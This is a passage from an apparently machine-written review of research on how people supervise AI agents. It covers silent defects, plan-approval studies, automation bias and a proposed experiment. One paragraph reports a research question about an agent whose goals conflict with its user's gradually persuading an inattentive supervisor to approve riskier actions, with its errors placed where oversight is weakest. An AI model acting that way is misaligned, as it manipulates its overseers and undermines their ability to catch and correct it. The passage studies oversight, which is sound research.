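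Better tests could turn some silent defects into visible failures, much as Endsley's barriers are meant to do. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. The air traffic aids had a similar weakness when both failed together. As with those aids, the remedy is independence, so the tests need to come from another source, such as a person who writes them from the original requirements.

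A supervisor who notices that something is wrong may still have trouble finding the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on how people locate and define errors in the work of agents that use a computer. It notes that building agents that reliably check their own work is still difficult.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to comparing degrees of automation. In a simulation, 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The study varied how much people took part in planning and carrying out the tasks. Taking part let people correct flawed plans and mistakes in execution, which improved the results. But it required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks it made the plan worse.

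These results partly fit the predicted trade-off, since less automation helped people correct the agent's mistakes but made the work more demanding. However, taking part did not help people judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. If so, people who are kept involved may still miss errors that they have the opportunity to correct.

Other experiments compare supervising an agent with doing the work alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent, on websites with manipulative designs. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting the playback continue and skipped those they disagreed with. Like most of the medical studies, this comparison can show the effect of supervising an agent rather than working without one, but not how much autonomy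 the agent should have.

### Which older findings apply to agents

The findings on attention seem to carry over best. Like the radiologists and the people in the air traffic experiments, programmers missed problems that weren't marked on the screen. The tasks and machines differed, so the weakness probably comes from how people search for errors rather than from one kind of software.

The evidence on taking over by hand is harder to apply to coding agents. A pilot or nurse may have only seconds or minutes to respond, whereas a programmer can often stop the agent, read a full record of its actions and restore an earlier version of the code. A 12-second delay in resolving an aircraft conflict has no obvious equivalent in programming. A missed defect may do much more harm than a slow response, especially if other people build on the faulty code before anyone notices. Agents that control equipment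 or send money are closer to the pilot's and nurse's situations, because their actions can be impossible to undo.

Whether people lose skill by using agents remains largely untested. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills "rusty". Measuring such a change would take months, as it did in the colonoscopy studies, and would require a comparison group of programmers who had kept writing code by hand.

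Feng and colleagues ask whether an agent with goals that conflict with its user's could exploit an inattentive supervisor by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions. Researchers running the older experiments did not have to consider this, because a stuck valve or a faulty sensor does not respond to how closely anyone is watching. If an agent did this, its errors would occur where supervision was weakest, and experiments with randomly placed errors would make supervision look more effective than it was.

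None of these studies of agents measures how many silent errors people catch at several degrees of automation, which the expected-cost rule requires. Researchers could measure this by giving one group of programmers an agent that submits its plan for approval, and another group a version of the same agent that plans and carries out the work without approval. Each programmer would receive many pieces of work without defects, then one with a hidden defect. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second caught the defect, an experiment with about 80 programmers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
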